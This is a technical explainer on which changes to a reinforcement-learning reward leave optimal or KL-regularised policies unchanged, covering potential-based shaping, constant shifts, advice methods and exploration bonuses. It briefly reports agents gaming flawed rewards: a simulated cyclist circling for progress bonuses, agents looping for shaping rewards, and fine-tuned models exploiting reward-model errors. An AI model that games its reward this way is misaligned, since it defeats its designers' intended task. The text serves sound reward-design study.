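# Which Changes to a Reward Function Leave the Optimal or Fine-Tuned Policy Unchanged

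## Rewards, policies and what counts as no change

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a number to each step a system takes. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers use the reward function to specify what they want, and there is always more than one reward function that specifies the same thing. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, doesn't change which course of action scores best. Other changes are harmless for less obvious reasons, and some that look harmless alter what the system learns to do. An *invariance* is a change to the reward that leaves some stated object, such as the best policy, unchanged.

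A system that earns a reward only on finishing a long task gets little guidance along the way and learns slowly, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions cannot change the best policy. These are now called potential-based shaping. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to the use of other additions, and showed that potential-based shaping can cut learning time substantially.

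Another reason is that designers now often learn a reward from human data instead of writing it by hand, and then need to know how far the learned reward is from the intended one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtracting one set of numbers from the other is a poor way to measure this. Two rewards can have very different numbers and still rank policies identically, as when one is the other multiplied by a million. Flipping the sign of a reward whose values are all tiny reverses the ranking but barely changes the numbers. Checking the learned reward on test data covers only situations like those in the data, and optimisation tends to push a system into other situations. Training a policy on the learned reward and scoring the result takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may be due to the training rather than the reward. Equivalent rewards can also help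 with inspection. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes searching among them for one that a person can read more easily.

People also change rewards deliberately. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention that earlier teams shifted their rewards so that the average for every prompt was zero. Anyone making such a change would want to know before training whether the resulting model will be the same.

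### States, returns and values

The standard setting is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

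Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The room's physics determine the transitions, which the thermostat influences but does not set.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the room has only two states, cold and comfortable. Turning the heater on always makes the room comfortable at the next step, and leaving it off always makes it cold. The reward is 1 for arriving at comfortable and 0 for arriving at cold, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

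The *return* of a whole course of action is its discounted total reward:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

A policy that always turns the heater on has return 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that never does has return 0, and one that flips a fair coin at every step has an expected return of 5. $J(\pi)$ denotes the expected return of a policy $\pi$, averaged over starting states. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher $J$, and several policies may tie for optimal. *Regret* is the expected return lost by using one policy instead of a better one, so the coin-flipping policy's regret against the best policy in this room is 5.

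Two further quantities break the return down by situation. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V_\pi(s')\big),$$

where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

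In the example, the best policy has value 10 in both states. Turning the heater on has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Leaving it off for one step and then acting optimally has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value under optimal behaviour, whether that action leads by 1 or by 0.001.

### A language model as a single choice

In fine-tuning from human feedback most of this machinery drops out. The reward comes from a *reward model*, a network that people have trained to predict human preferences, and Lambert lists what else changes. The prompt $x$ plays the part of the starting state. The action is the entire response $y$. In the usual setup the response does not determine the next prompt, so the episode ends after one action, and there is nothing to discount. The return is then just the reward $r(x,y)$, and so is the Q-value.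 (Conversations of several turns can bring the longer horizon back.)

Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C:

| Response | Probability under the starting model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The starting model's expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. A policy that gives B probability $b$ and C probability $c$ has expected reward $b + 2c$, which is largest when $c$ is 1. Plain maximisation therefore picks C every time, for an expected reward of 2. The starting probabilities don't affect this result, which would be the same even if the starting model produced C once in a billion attempts.

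Teams usually do not want that much freedom for the optimiser, because a reward model is only an approximation. Pure maximisation may exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which fine-tuning starts. In words, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference policy. In symbols,

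$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts. This is *KL-regularised fine-tuning*. In the three-response example $\beta$, the *KL coefficient*, is 1.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt it is

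$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probability, averaged over the responses the new policy gives. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers A has divergence log(1/0.5), about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A policy that always answers C has divergence log(1/0.2), about 1.61, because the reference policy produced C less often. A policy that swaps the probabilities of A and C, and so still gives all three responses, has divergence of about 0.27. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a policy that can collect more reward but is penalized for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some response probability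 zero, any policy that sometimes gives that response has infinite divergence.

Swapping the divergence's two arguments changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. From "always C" to the reference policy it is 1.61, but in the other direction it is infinite, because the reference policy sometimes answers A and "always C" never does. Fine-tuning puts the trained policy first, so the divergence averages over the trained policy's responses.

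A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty serves to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety where plain maximisation would collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The optimal policy under the penalty is the reference policy reweighted toward high-reward responses, so in the example it keeps some probability on A and B. The penalty is common but not universal. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several teams that got better performance with $\beta$ set to 0.

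### Three things a change can leave alone

Whether a change to the reward makes a difference depends on what is supposed to stay the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this by taking any object that can be computed from a reward function and grouping together all the rewards that give the same object. A change is harmless for that object if the new reward is in the same group as the old one. Three objects matter most here: the set of optimal policies, the ranking of all policies by expected return (the *policy order*), and the exact probabilities of a policy trained with a penalty such as the KL term.

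The set of optimal policies is the easiest to preserve. In the three-response example, raising the reward of B from 1 to 1.9 still leaves C with the highest reward. "Always C" therefore remains the only optimal policy, and a perfect maximiser would behave as before.

This edit changes the policy order. Under the original rewards, "always B" and a policy that flips a fair coin between A and C both earn 1 on average. After the edit, "always B" earns 1.9 and the coin-flipper still earns 1. The ranking of the three responses is still A, B, C from worst to best. Preserving the policy order is more demanding because it also covers policies that mix responses, whose ranking depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat "same optimal policies" and "same ordering of policies" as separate standards for this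 reason. The same ordering implies the same optimal policies, since the optimal policies are those at the top of the order.

Doubling every reward preserves the policy order because it doubles every expected return, but it can still change a trained policy. A *soft-optimal policy* maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus or minus a KL penalty. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that spreads its probability evenly. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference policy that takes every action equally often, since the two differ only by a constant.

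The two-state room shows what doubling does. Give entropy a weight of 1. The heater's setting at one step does not affect what the agent can earn later, so only the immediate rewards of 1 and 0 matter, and the soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its reward. It turns the heater on 73% of the time. Double the reward and the figure becomes 88%. The optimal policy is "always on" in both cases, and the policy order is identical. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general fact: scaling a reward up tends to make the soft-optimal policy less random and scaling it down tends to make it more so. (Symbols clash in this literature. For Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the weight on entropy, whereas in language-model papers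 $\beta$ is the weight itself.)

Within a fixed environment, a change that preserves the soft-optimal probabilities also preserves the policy order, and a change that preserves the policy order also preserves the optimal policies. The reverse implications do not hold. Doubling the rewards preserves the policy order but changes the soft-optimal probabilities, and raising B to 1.9 preserves the optimal policies but changes the policy order.

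A reward change that has no effect in one fixed environment can change the optimal policy in another. In the two-state room the heater never fails, so the reward for "heater on, room ends up cold" is never received, and setting it to −1000 affects none of the three objects. If the heater instead fails one time in ten, turning it on has an expected immediate reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1000 = −99.1, and the best policy is to leave it off. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use a stronger notion of equivalence, under which two rewards must share their optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The −1000 edit does not meet this condition, although multiplying the reward function by a positive constant does.

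The standard a designer needs depends on the training method. If an algorithm reliably finds an optimal policy, and any optimal policy will do, preserving the optimal set is enough. Practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy order. Then a policy that is second best under the new reward is also second best under the original. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the reward change must preserve the exact probabilities that the optimal policy assigns.

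Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the penalty from the objective, but the starting model probably still influences the result. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose 2026 work Lambert describes, argue that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the ones closest to the original model in KL divergence. A change to the reward could then leave the set of optimal policies unchanged but alter which of them training reaches.

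## Rescaling, constant shifts and potential-based shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the simplest harmless change. Just as doubling the rewards doubles every expected return, for any constant $k$

$$J_{kR}(\pi) = k\,J_R(\pi),$$

so with $k$ above zero the policy order stays as it was. Regret does change, because the gaps between policies also grow by a factor of $k$. In the two-state room with tenfold rewards, the coin-flipping policy has a regret of 50 instead of 5. If $k$ is zero all policies tie, and a negative $k$ reverses the order.

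Utility theory has the same freedom. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. They proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Replacing a utility $u$ by $ku + b$, with $k$ positive, preserves the choices between all lotteries, and no other replacement does. The change from $u$ to $ku + b$ is called a *positive affine map*, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example.

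A policy is in effect a lottery over courses of action, with the return as the utility, so a positive affine map of the return preserves the ranking of policies. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, the constant $b$ is added once to each whole outcome. Designers of reward functions usually add a constant to each step instead, so it is added more times over a long course of action than over a short one, which can change the ranking.

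### A constant at every step

Adding 0.2 to every reward in the two-state room raises every policy's return by 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 2, because the task never ends. The returns of 10, 5 and 0 become 12, 7 and 2, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. In general, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return in a discounted task that never ends. The shift also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every episode lasts the same number of steps.

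Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when the agent can influence how long the task lasts. Suppose an agent can end a task at once for a reward of 1, or take ten steps that earn nothing, and there is no discounting. Ending at once is better. If we add 0.2 per step, ending at once earns 1.2 and the ten steps earn 2.0, so taking the ten steps is now better. The two options are worth the same when the constant is 1/9. Discounting alone does not prevent this change. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and the same 0.2 added, the ten steps still earn about 1.30, compared with 1.2 for ending at once.

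Negative constants favor shorter episodes. If ten steps of work earn 2 in total and quitting after one step earns 1, a penalty of 0.2 per step reduces the total for working to 0 and the total for quitting to 0.8, so quitting becomes the better choice.

One fix is to keep giving the agent the constant after the task ends, as if it stayed in a final state forever. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, both options then gain exactly 2. Ending at once is worth 3 and the ten steps are worth 2, which restores the original gap of 1.

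### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell studied a much larger family of additions. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* they take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, called a *potential*, and add the discounted change in it to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + R(s,a,s').$$

The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. The theorem is that $R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities.

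The quickest proof adds up the shaping terms along a path. Over three steps they are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and so

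$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The policy has no influence on the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies and the regret of each one, as well as the set of optimal policies. The name comes from an analogy with physics, which Jenner and colleagues develop. The energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on the start and end points, and potential-based shaping has the same property.

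Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of a never-ending discounted task is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential, $\Phi = c/(\gamma - 1)$. The shaping term is then $(\gamma-1)\Phi = c$ at every step. For $c$ = 0.2 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the potential is −2, and subtracting it from every return gives the increase of 2 found above. With $\gamma$ = 1, the formula divides by zero, and no constant potential produces a nonzero bonus.

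A second proof works state by state and shows what happens to the Q-values. The optimal Q-function $Q^*$ is the unique solution of the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

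This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is $Q^* - \Phi$. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in state $s$, which does not change the differences between them. It shifts the Q-function of any fixed policy in the same way.

We can check this in the two-state room by giving the comfortable state a potential of 5 and the cold state a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 for warming up a cold room, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for staying comfortable, −5 for letting a comfortable room go cold, and 0 for staying cold. From the comfortable state, leaving the heater on forever now has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 instead of 10, and switching it off for one step has a return of −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 instead of 9. Both returns fall by 5, so leaving the heater on is still better by 1.

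The shift suggests aiming for a potential $\Phi(s)$ equal to the optimal value of each state, which makes the optimal value under the shaped reward zero everywhere. In the room both optimal values are 10, so the shaping term is −1 at every step. Turning the heater on then gives a reward of 0 and leaving it off gives −1, so an agent that looks only at the next reward acts optimally. The optimal values aren't known in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses minus the number of grid moves to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential for a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. In a variant where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, the potential rises with each flag collected.

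### A bonus for progress that pays for going in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A small version of an example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the goal from the first position gives a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

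Suppose each move forward between positions earns a bonus of 3. A forward move then has a reward of 2 and a backward move still has a reward of −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The direct route earns 106 in total. An agent that first shuttles back and forth a hundred times earns 206, and a longer detour always earns more, so the agent can always gain by delaying the goal further.

The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A forward move again earns a reward of 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore adds up to −2, as it did before shaping. The total reward rises from 97 to 106 for the direct route and from 95 to 104 for the route with one detour, because shaping adds 9 to every route that reaches the goal.

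Potential-based shaping gives looping no advantage over any other behaviour from the same starting state. Single steps around a loop can still earn large shaping rewards. Those rewards are guaranteed to sum to zero only without discounting, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping theory.

### Why no other addition is safe everywhere

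The other half of the 1999 theorem is that if $F(s,a,s')$ does not equal $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any $\Phi$, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward function $R$ for which $R$ and $R + F$ have different optimal policies. Such an $F$ may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in the environment at hand, or in most environments, but this is not guaranteed for every environment and every $R$. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only addition that is safe in every case for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics. A designer who knows the transition probabilities exactly has more options, such as next-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same.

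To sketch the reason, suppose that for every state $s$, $F$ has the same discounted total along every infinite path from $s$, and call that total $-\Phi(s)$. The total is also the first step's $F$ plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next state, so $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$. Rearranging gives the potential-based form, $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. An $F$ without this form must therefore have different totals along two paths from the same state. If the dynamics let the agent choose between those paths and $R$ is zero everywhere, both paths are optimal under $R$, but the one with the smaller total is not optimal under $R + F$.

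Ng, Harada and Russell's version assumes that any state could lead to any other, but designers usually know more than that. In a grid world, for instance, they know that the agent moves only between neighbouring squares, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping (with a bounded potential) is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, a different action could lead to each. This means that in some possible environment the agent controls which of the two it reaches.

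They also give a test that doesn't require guessing $\Phi$. It compares the discounted totals of $F$ along two two-step routes with the same starting and final states. If $F$ is potential-based, the totals are always equal. The naive bicycle bonus fails the test once there is discounting. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, a step forward and then back gives a total of 3, while a step back and then forward gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Passing the test everywhere proves that $F$ is potential-based only if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state.

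### Conditions that are easy to miss

The telescoping proof works only if the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes or is the same for every policy. Neither is guaranteed in a task that ends.

Suppose an agent chooses between two exits. Exit A gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, exit B gives a reward of 0 and has potential 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Shaping adds 1.8 to the reward for exit B, so the agent now prefers it to exit A, which still gives 1. The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. If a network learns the potential, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly, because training does not ensure it.

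With discounting, a non-zero potential at the terminal state can change the optimal policy even if there is only one such state, because the leftover term then depends on how long the episode lasts. This happened with the dawdling agent in the per-step example. Adding 0.2 per step is equivalent to using a potential of −2 everywhere, including the terminal state, and the leftover term $-2\gamma^T$ is less negative the longer the agent takes. If the terminal potential is set to zero, the bonus on the last step is 2 instead of 0.2, and dawdling no longer helps. In the bicycle example, the goal's potential of 9 did no harm because there was one goal and no discounting. Setting it to zero would lower the final reward from 100 to 91 and bring the direct route's total back to 97.

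An episode may also end because time runs out, whatever state the agent is in. The potential at the last step then has to be zero in every state, including states where it is non-zero earlier in the episode.

The shaping term must use the same discount as the agent's returns. A designer might drop the $\gamma$ and reward the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the two-state room, suppose cold has a potential of 20 and comfortable has a potential of 0. This potential favors the wrong state, but a correct shaping term still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Staying cold then adds −2 per step, for a total return of −20. Turning the heater on and leaving it on adds −20 once and earns the usual 10, for a total of −10, so using the heater is still better by 10. With the plain difference, staying cold returns 0 and using the heater returns −10, so the optimal policy is to stay in the cold.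 Dropping the $\gamma$ gives the agent an extra reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$ for each visit to a state $s$ after time zero.

If the task never ends, the potential must also be bounded, which it always is with finitely many states. With infinitely many states, an unbounded potential can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, and so on, the potential in state $n$ is $2^n$, and $\gamma$ = 0.5. Moving up by one gives a shaping reward of 0.5 × $2^{n+1}$ − $2^n$ = 0, so climbing for ever from state 0 adds nothing to the return. Staying in state 0 gives a shaping reward of −0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. If staying has a true return of 0.5 and climbing for ever has a true return of 0, the shaped returns are −0.5 and 0, so shaping makes climbing the better policy.

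### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so any benefit must come during learning. For the simplest learning algorithms, that benefit can be described exactly. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each step. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$.

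Wiewiora shows by induction that the two agents make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences. In the room example, the potential is 5 for comfortable and 0 for cold, and the shaped agent's table starts at zero. Each agent turns the heater on in the cold state. The shaped agent receives a reward of 1 + 4.5 and predicts no further reward, so its estimate was too low by 5.5. The unshaped agent receives a reward of 1 and predicts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the comfortable state, so its estimate was also too low by 5.5.

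The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore choose actions with the same probabilities if their choice rule depends only on the differences between Q-values. Such rules include always taking the best action, taking it except for occasional random actions, and choosing each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its Q-value. The probabilities can change if the agents choose actions in proportion to the Q-values themselves. With Q-values of 1 and 2, such an agent takes the better action two thirds of the time, but with 11 and 12 it does so only 52% of the time.

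This equivalence also shows how a legitimate potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, when an agent must reach a goal quickly and its initial values are too low, finding the goal even once can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. The optimal policy is the same in both cases.

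For a small table of values, Wiewiora advises setting the initial values instead of using shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to systems that store their estimates in neural networks, because changing one estimate also changes others.

### Potentials that depend on actions or on time

People often want to give advice about actions ("turn right here") more than about states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended the potential to state-action pairs, with the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The sum still telescopes but now leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. Each action's Q-value falls by $\Phi(s,a)$, so the differences between actions change.

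In the two-state room, the heater's Q-values are 10 for "on" and 9 for "off". A potential of 3 for "on" and 0 for "off" is meant to favour the right action, but it changes the Q-values to 7 and 9, so an agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value leaves the heater off. The agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before choosing to get the correct policy, so changing the reward alone is not enough.

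Devlin and Kudenko (2012) let the potential change over time. Their shaping term is

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

with the potential at the moment of arrival for the new state and the potential at the moment of departure for the old one. The arrival term of each step cancels the departure term of the next, and what remains is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. The optimal policies do not change, and in tasks with several agents neither do the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one has no equivalent in a choice of initial values. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof omits tasks that end, where the condition on terminal potentials is again necessary.

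The timing matters in practice because many systems store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and the potential may have changed since the agent took a stored step. According to Bahrpeyma, updating only the arrival potential then breaks the cancellation, and the theorem no longer applies. Computing both potentials from the current version gives ordinary potential-based shaping, but the shaped reward changes slightly with each revision. The theorem does not address whether the learner can cope with those changes. Bahrpeyma also warns that if the potential depends on the learner's own internal estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose states include those estimates, and does not necessarily extend to the optimal policies of the original task.

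### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Finding a good potential can be hard. It would be easier to write down any reward that seems helpful, called the advice, and have an algorithm convert it into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for this in 2015, *dynamic potential-based advice*. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. Once $\Phi$ is accurate, the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average, so the agent in effect receives the advice through a potential that varies with state, action and time.

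As with other action-dependent potentials, the agent has to add a correction before it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the right correction was the initial potential $\Phi_0$, so no correction would be needed if $\Phi$ started at zero. Had this been correct, a designer could have added any bounded reward without affecting the optimal policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan coauthored, identifies an error in the argument. The shaping terms from time $t$ onward sum to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which uses the potential at time $t$, so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action the agent ever takes.

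The 2015 experiments used only good advice, which does not reveal the error. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice in a two-by-two grid, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser gives it 1 for moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but the method with the correct term $\Phi_t$ did. When the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential grows more negative during learning, so the correction the agent adds now is larger than the shaping it received earlier, and this discourages the moves the adviser recommends.

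An alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values and a separate value function for the advice, adds a weighted advice term when it chooses actions, and lowers the weight to zero during training. PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it beat the unadvised learner in a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. However, the weight was set to decay faster for bad advice than for good advice, which in practice requires some idea of how good the advice is.

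### Bonuses for exploration

In tasks where reward is very rare, designers often give the agent a bonus for seeking out new or surprising situations. This is called *intrinsic motivation*, and the agent may pursue the bonus instead of the task. In one known failure, an agent stays in front of a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one. These bonuses usually depend on the agent's whole training history, so the 1999 theorem does not cover them.

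Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, take such a bonus and make the agent pay it back. The agent receives the bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots$ as usual until the last step of the episode, $N-1$. Its bonus at that step is

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n,$$

which brings the discounted total for the episode to exactly zero. This preserves the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on actions that the agent takes later. A normalised version also subtracts the average bonus from every step before the last and adjusts the repayment to match. That is a constant shift per step, and the final repayment keeps it from rewarding longer or shorter episodes.

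Both versions were tested on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for visiting a square shrinks with each repeat visit. The table shows the results for a weak bonus, which rarely changes the optimal policy, and a strong one, which often does. The discount factor also differs between the two settings, so episode lengths are comparable only within a column.

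| Reward during training | Weak bonus: steps to converge, final episode length | Strong bonus: steps to converge, final episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus with repayment, normalised | 1.67 million, 36.4 | 1.26 million, 51.2 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million, 37.3 | 6.07 million, 62.0 |
| Bonus with repayment, not normalised | 2.29 million, 37.1 | did not converge |
| No bonus | 2.95 million, 35.9 | did not converge |

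With the strong bonus, the normalised version learned almost five times as fast as the plain bonus and reached the goal in fewer steps. With the weak bonus, the plain version was slightly faster, and the agent without any bonus ended up with the shortest episodes. The version without normalisation has the same theoretical guarantee as the normalised one, yet it failed completely in the harder setting. Forbes and colleagues suggest that it failed because positive bonuses followed by one large deduction teach the agent at first that the places where episodes end, including the goal, are bad.

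*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the idea in a method called *generalized reward matching*. The method later subtracts every bonus in full, either at any single later step or in parts over several. The paper proves that any potential-based addition that preserves the optimal policies has this form.

Such schemes have a weakness in long episodes. The deduction that cancels a bonus must grow to make up for discounting, so at $\gamma$ = 0.99 a bonus from the start of a thousand-step episode requires a deduction about 23,000 times its size at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents without an exploration bonus seldom score. When the deduction came at the end of the episode, the agent never scored. Deducting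 each bonus one step later worked better, but significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES did well early on, then got rapidly worse as the weight on the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. None of these methods beat the plain bonus, although each has a proof that it preserves the optimal policy.

The ADOPS method changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look good. It compares the estimated task return of an action with that of the current policy. Suppose the policy has an expected return of 10 from the task and 2 from bonuses, while some action has 9 from the task and 4 from bonuses. The action is worse at the task, but its total of 13 exceeds the policy's 12. ADOPS therefore lowers the action's bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings its total just below 12. If an action is at least as good as the policy at the task but has a lower total, ADOPS raises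 the bonus.

All versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than the earlier protected methods. They also averaged higher scores than the plain bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for a version that phases in the corrections during training. The comparison used one game, with 20 runs of most methods.

ADOPS preserves the optimal policies with additions that no potential can produce. This is consistent with the necessity half of the 1999 theorem, which rules out such an addition only if it is fixed and must be safe for every environment and every reward. ADOPS instead uses estimates of the task's own values to adjust its addition to the environment it is in. Its guarantee is weaker, because it depends on those estimates being accurate and on the assumption that training never settles on a policy when a nearly identical one is clearly better. The guarantee also covers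 only the optimal policies, so ADOPS may still change the order of the other policies.

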